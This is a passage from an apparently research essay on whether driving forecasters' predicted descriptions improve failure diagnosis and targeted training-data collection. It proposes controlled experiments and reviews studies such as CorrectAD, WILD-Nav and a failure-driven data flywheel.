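Some scenes should contain no fault, only a driver who did something unlikely. An engineer who finds a fault in one of these scenes is wrong, however convincing the description is.

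For each failure, the engineers would name the cause, state how confident they are, and predict which of ten new scenes the model will get wrong. The researchers would measure how long each engineer takes to find the correct cause. If an engineer hasn't found it after, say, 45 minutes, the case must stay in the results as unsolved, because a group that solved only the easy cases would otherwise look fast. The researchers would also measure the share of all diagnoses that were wrong even though the engineer was at least 80% confident.

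A third group could use the forecaster that produces descriptions, but with the descriptions hidden. If this group found faults as well as the group that saw the descriptions, any advantage over the end-to-end model would have come from some other difference between the models.

The study could be fairly small. If engineers with the end-to-end model diagnose half the failures correctly, about 93 diagnoses per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70% at the 5% significance level. With six failures per engineer, that means at least 16 engineers in each group. About 24 would be safer, because engineers differ in skill and so each engineer's six results are not independent.

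Descriptions might well make diagnosis faster but less accurate, or the reverse. Suppose they cut the typical diagnosis time from 20 minutes to 10 but raised the share of confident wrong diagnoses from 10% to 25%. That could be acceptable if engineers checked each diagnosis with a quick substitution test, but expensive if they went straight out to record new traffic.

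## Does a diagnosis lead to better training data?

The second half of the claim is that engineers who know the cause of a failure also know which data to collect. Driving companies already try to work this way without predicted descriptions. As Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, describe it, the deployment team passes failures to product managers, who write a request for similar scenes. A data team then records and annotates those scenes, which often takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars per scenario. The full loop has six steps:

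1. Collect forecasts that failed.
2. Name what they have in common.
3. Turn the name into a query that a search program or a recording crew can follow.
4. Find, record or generate matching examples.
5. Retrain the model with them.
6. Test the model on new cases of that kind, and on everything else.

A predicted description could help with the second step and perhaps the third. It is worth having only if a better name for the failure produces a better result at the sixth step than collecting whatever the model gets wrong.

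### From a confusion to a query

In Kuo and colleagues' example, the model predicted "TurnLeft" for a car that kept its lane. Adding training data found with the obvious query, "left turns", could easily make the model worse.

In an invented case, the failures all come from shared lanes. Engineers count the training examples from these lanes and find 900 left turns and 100 cars going straight, because most of the recordings come from the morning rush, when drivers turn off towards an industrial estate. Over a whole day, only 40% of cars turn left there. Adding 500 left turns would raise their share of the training examples from 90% to 93%. To bring it down to 40%, the engineers need 1,250 more cars going straight. The manoeuvre named in the description, the left turn, is the one that already appears too often in the training data.

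Other findings would call for other queries, although the predicted and reference descriptions are the same in every row of this table:

| What the engineers find | What to collect |
|---|---|
| Too few cars going straight from shared lanes | Cars going straight from shared lanes |
| Hardly any recordings of shared lanes | All traffic in shared lanes, whatever it does |
| Few left-hand bends, so the model takes any curve for a turn | Cars following their lane round a left-hand bend |
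| The same share of left turns as on the road | Nothing, because some wrong guesses are unavoidable |
| A map that wrongly marks the lane as left-turn only | Nothing, because the map needs correcting |

To tell these cases apart, the engineers have to count training examples by type of place and check the map. A description that mentioned the shared lane would get them closer to a useful query, provided the model had actually relied on that lane.

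### The arithmetic of rare cases

A good query matters most when the missing cases are rare. Let n be the number of examples that engineers need and p the frequency of the event in ordinary driving. A search program has a precision a, the share of its results that are true cases, and a recall r, the share of all true cases that it finds. Then

clips that people must review = n / a

clips that the archive must contain = n / (p × r)

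Suppose, to use invented numbers, that engineers need 2,000 examples of an event that occurs in one clip out of 20,000. Without a search, they would have to review 40 million random clips. If one in ten clips returned by a search shows the event, they review 20,000. At 30 seconds per clip, that takes 167 hours instead of about 333,000. The archive must still contain enough examples, and if the search finds only half of them, it has to hold 80 million clips.

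*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of rare driving scenes. The researchers wrote rules for categories such as roadworks that force a change of route, cyclists who lose control, and vehicles that cut aggressively into the car's lane. The rules use the objects, tracks, maps and predictions that Waymo's software had already stored with each drive. The researchers also used Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, to search the database for some unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles (0.1%). Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in 3,000 of the original driving.

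The 30% is the precision of the search. Xu and colleagues do not report recall, so the rules may have missed many rare scenes that nobody had thought to describe. People also chose the categories in advance rather than deriving them from a particular model's failures.

Forecasting failures are easier to find than most rare events because every recording includes the path actually taken. A program can run the forecaster on all the recordings and keep the scenes with large errors. It can also use rules to label the predicted and actual paths, then keep every case of "left instead of straight". People may still have to discard faulty tracks, but neither search needs a model that outputs words.

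### How much targeting adds

Four recent studies retrained a model on examples chosen to target its weaknesses. Three are about planning and one is about collision warnings; none is about forecasting.

Ma and colleagues came closest to automating the whole process, from finding failures to retraining. They ran UniAD, the planner with separate readable tasks, on recorded scenes and collected those where its planned path hit something. They then gave GPT-4o, an outside language model, the video with UniAD's output drawn on it. GPT-4o classified the cause as foreground, background or weather, described it, and generated a request such as "dimly lit scenes with unclear road markings". The system retrieved training scenes that matched the request and used a video generator to produce new scenes from their layouts. The researchers then fine-tuned UniAD on the old and new data together.

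The table gives UniAD's error against the human driver's path, averaged over the first three seconds, and the share of its plans that collide.

| Data added | Error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original UniAD) | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| Random training samples, repeated | 1.09 m | 0.35% |
| Generated videos, without failure analysis | 1.06 m | 0.31% |
| Failure analysis, without generated videos | 1.03 m | 0.29% |
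| Generated videos, with failure analysis | 0.98 m | 0.19% |

The most informative comparison is between the third row and the last, because both use generated videos but only in the last are they matched to failures. The collision rate falls by more than a third, but Ma and colleagues do not say whether the versions received equal amounts of data. On VAD, another planner, the full method reduced collisions only from 0.22% to 0.20%.

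The numbers of failures are also small. According to the abstract, the system corrected 62.5% of failure cases on this dataset, but UniAD's published failure count fell from 22 to 14 over three rounds, a reduction of 36%. The 62.5% figure matches the share of failures that the third round did not fix, which was 10 of the 16 left after the second round.

A better-controlled test appears in the work of Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They wanted to teach driving models to cope with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Their recordings contained no suitable scenes, so they rebuilt recorded streets in 3D and inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian. They divided the scenes into four difficulty levels according to how soon the car would hit the pedestrian, from 1.1 to 2 seconds after the pedestrian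 became visible. After each round of training, they measured the failure rate at each level and used it to divide up the next 400 scenes:

share of a level = max(its failure rate, 0.05) / sum of the same quantity over all levels

For example, failure rates of 60%, 40%, 20% and 2% would give the four levels 192, 128, 64 and 16 scenes.

An experiment on ReCogDrive, one of the driving VLAs, compared this rule with other ways of dividing up the scenes, using the same number of training steps for every version. Before the extra training, the share of planned paths that avoid the pedestrian in the critical moments was 0.390.

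| Division of new scenes among the levels | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.691 |
| Equal shares | 0.691 |
| By failure rates measured once | 0.723 |
| By failure rates measured after every round | 0.751 |

This is good but not conclusive evidence that failure rates can improve the choice of data. The test scenes come from only 20 streets. The 95% interval for the best version, 0.715 to 0.787, excludes the random version's score but includes the score of the version measured once. The interval also does not account for variation between training runs.

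The random version seems to have used the same kind of constructed scene as the others, not ordinary driving. All four versions therefore benefited from the researchers' decision to train on hidden pedestrians, which they made before measuring any failures. Training without the failure rates produced about five-sixths of the total improvement (0.301 of 0.361). Once engineers have chosen the right situation, a finer diagnosis may add only a little.

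Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, chose training examples by error alone. Their model, WILD-Nav, learns from videos of people walking through cities and plans a path to a given point five seconds ahead. They ran it on 287,820 new examples and selected the 3% with the highest average error and the 3% with the highest final error, together 4.9% of the set. They then fine-tuned the model on these hard examples, on random ones, or on both. The table gives average and final errors in metres on separate test examples. The hard test cases are those where the original model did worst.

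| Fine-tuning data | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 / 0.074 | 0.286 / 0.247 |
| Random | 0.091 / 0.072 | 0.277 / 0.231 |
| Hard | 0.121 / 0.102 | 0.230 / 0.165 |
| Hard and random | 0.093 / 0.079 | 0.217 / 0.160 |

Fine-tuning on hard examples reduced the average error on hard cases by 20%, compared with 3% for random examples, but increased the average error across all cases by 29%. The mixture reduced error on hard cases the most and avoided most of the added error on other cases. Xia and colleagues do not give the size of each fine-tuning set, so the mixture may have done better than the hard examples partly because it contained more data.

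The random version also controls for a selection effect. If engineers choose scenes because a model did badly on them, its results on those scenes will probably look somewhat better after retraining, whatever the new data are. Without a random version, engineers could mistake this improvement for the effect of their diagnosis.

*Beyond the Beep* has no such comparison. In it, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) report on BADAS-2.0, a model their employer, Nexar, built to warn of collisions from dashcam video. The previous version was weak on rare situations such as animals on the road, junctions at night and bad weather. The company searched its indexed archive for these situations. It also ran the old model over millions of drives and had people review the clips with high risk scores. The separate searches were a sensible addition, because reviewers would never see a collision to which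 the old model gave a low risk score.

The model detected 78.9% of collisions with animals in advance, up from 66.1%, and its false alarms in that group fell. But the number of labelled videos also grew from about 40,000 to 178,500, and the training method changed. Early detection improved most for collisions with infrastructure, from 68.8% to 90.6%, though that category is not on the list of targeted queries. In rain, which is on the list, early detection stayed at 94.6%, though other measures improved. Goldshmidt and colleagues credit the targeted data, but more data of any kind might have produced much of the improvement.

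### Where the diagnoses came from

None of these five papers used a model's own predicted description to choose which data to add, but other researchers may have tried it.

| Study | Basis for choosing data | Random data for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | An outside model's account of the cause | Yes, but equal size not stated |
| Luo and colleagues | Collision rates by difficulty, in a situation that people chose | Yes, with equal training steps |
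| Xia and colleagues | Trajectory error | Yes, but equal size not stated |
| Goldshmidt and colleagues | Weak categories and the old model's risk scores | No |
| Xu and colleagues, at Waymo | Categories of rare scenes that people chose | No |

CorrectAD comes closest, because GPT-4o was given UniAD's detections and predictions. These are readable, though they are boxes and paths, not words. The paper did not test whether GPT-4o would have written worse requests from the video and the planned path alone.

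They did compare its explanations with those of human experts and found that asking in several steps increased the agreement between them. But agreement with experts doesn't make an explanation correct. In one published example, the explanations from the experts and GPT-4o both include reduced tyre grip on a wet road. A "collision" in this study means that a planned path overlapped a recorded object, with no tyres involved, so poor grip cannot have been the cause. Poor visibility in the rain, which both explanations also include, could have been the cause. A request for rainy scenes may have been useful, then, even though part of the reason for it was wrong.

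WILD-Nav would have allowed a direct test of predicted descriptions, because it outputs one of 20 named actions alongside each path. Rules compute the correct action from the recorded path, much as Kuo and colleagues' filters do. The original model named the right action in 94.9% of the hard cases and in 96.5% of ordinary cases from a different test set. Wrong names were thus only slightly more common among failures, and engineers who collected data only where the name was wrong would have ignored about 95% of the hard cases.

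This probably understates how useful descriptions could be for traffic forecasts. WILD-Nav is given the point it has to reach, so it rarely has to guess the direction. Its average error on hard cases was under 30 centimetres, and most of its failures were inaccurate paths for the right action. A forecaster that has to guess whether another car will turn should more often make mistakes that a word can express, such as predicting the wrong action.

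Xia and colleagues also showed a larger model the hard cases and what happened next, and had it assign each failure to a stage. Scenes where the walker stopped among dense crowds mostly had planning errors, while scenes with traffic signs had more rule violations. The researchers could have used these findings to request training data, but they used them only to describe the failures.

Collecting rare scenes is no substitute for a diagnosis. Xia and colleagues scored each example by how unusual its combination of objects and movement was. Only 14% of the rarest 5% were hard for the model, so a team that collected rare scenes would mostly get ones the model already handled well. The team would also miss most of the hard cases, because 76% of them were not rare.

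### Forgetting and distorted frequencies

Training on a narrow set of examples can damage a model's existing abilities, because it changes the weights those abilities depend on. Researchers call this forgetting, and it may explain why WILD-Nav's overall error rose after training on hard examples alone. When Luo and colleagues trained ReCogDrive only on their constructed data, its error on ordinary driving rose by 41.3%. When half of the training data was ordinary driving, the error rose by only 4.3%, and the score for avoiding pedestrians was only slightly lower, at 0.767 instead of 0.796. Engineers have little reason not to mix in old data, since it takes little extra effort.

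Distorted frequencies are harder to avoid in forecasting. Suppose that of 1,000 cars in shared lanes, 300 turn left and 700 go straight. A model that has learned these proportions correctly gives "straight" as the most likely path, so its failures are the 300 left turns. If engineers find another 300 left turns like them and add these to the training data, 600 of the 1,300 examples turn left. A model retrained on them will tend to give left turns a probability of about 46% instead of the correct 30%.

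They can avoid this by choosing examples by situation instead of outcome, which means collecting every car in a shared lane, whatever it does. If they need extra examples of one outcome, they can weight the examples to restore the true proportions. Here each left turn would count 0.65 times (30% divided by 46.2%) and each car going straight 1.3 times.

Luo and colleagues' experiment shows how misleading the results can be without such a precaution. For each scene with a hidden pedestrian, they built a matching one with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When they left the matching scenes out of training, the pedestrian score rose from 0.751 to 0.944. But the car had learned to slow down for no reason. In test scenes without a pedestrian, its planned progress was 22% of the expert's, compared with 67% when the matching scenes were included and 88% for the original model. Its rate of unnecessary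 braking was 5%, below the researchers' 10% limit for accepting a model, so that check alone would not have been enough to detect the problem.

The test conditions also have to match how people will use the model. After retraining, AutoVLA's pedestrian score more than doubled in a test of its planned paths along an expert's drive. But when it controlled the simulated car itself, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of trials, up from 36% before retraining. Further training on situations that the model had driven itself into reduced the collision rate to 12%.

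### Four ways to spend the same budget

A fair test of the second half of the claim would start with one forecaster that outputs words, such as Kuo and colleagues', and one large archive of recordings. Researchers would select 20,000 extra examples in each of four ways:

- By predicted description: the model's words contradict the recorded path.
- By error alone: the distance between the predicted and recorded paths is largest.
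- By output labels: the words that rules compute from the predicted path contradict the recorded path.
- At random.

A copy of the same model would be trained on each set for the same number of steps, with the same share of old data and the same correction for distorted frequencies. An end-to-end model, the fifth in the comparison, would be trained on examples chosen by its output labels to show whether a model can do equally well without descriptions.

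Before training, the researchers should check how far the first and third sets overlap. If the predicted word and the label on the predicted path agree in 19 cases out of 20, the two sets will be nearly identical, and the researchers couldn't detect a difference between the resulting models with an experiment of practical size. The description would then have barely changed which data were chosen. The sets should differ where the word doesn't affect the decoder's output, or where the word concerns something the path alone doesn't show, such as which car the driver is yielding to.

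The test cases need to be chosen independently of the four selection rules, because a test set made up of large errors, for example, would favour the model trained on large errors. Researchers could draw 2,000 cars at random from new recordings of shared lanes. If a model wrongly predicts a turn for 30% of them, the sampling uncertainty is about 2 percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a fall to 25% but not to 29%. Researchers would also need to train several times on each training set, since two runs on the same data can differ, and to test separately on all other traffic.

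The claim gains support only if the set chosen by description beats the set chosen by output labels. If those two sets worked equally well and both beat the random set, targeting would have worked, but the model's descriptions would not have been needed. If a set chosen by error alone did as well as either, engineers would not need to name the confusion.

This automatic version leaves out the engineer, who might read "TurnLeft", look at the map and think of shared lanes. A second version could give teams of engineers the same failures and the same hours, show the predicted descriptions to only half the teams, and let each team write its own queries. Review time would count towards the budget, so a team with a precise query could collect more examples than a team searching through thousands of irrelevant clips.
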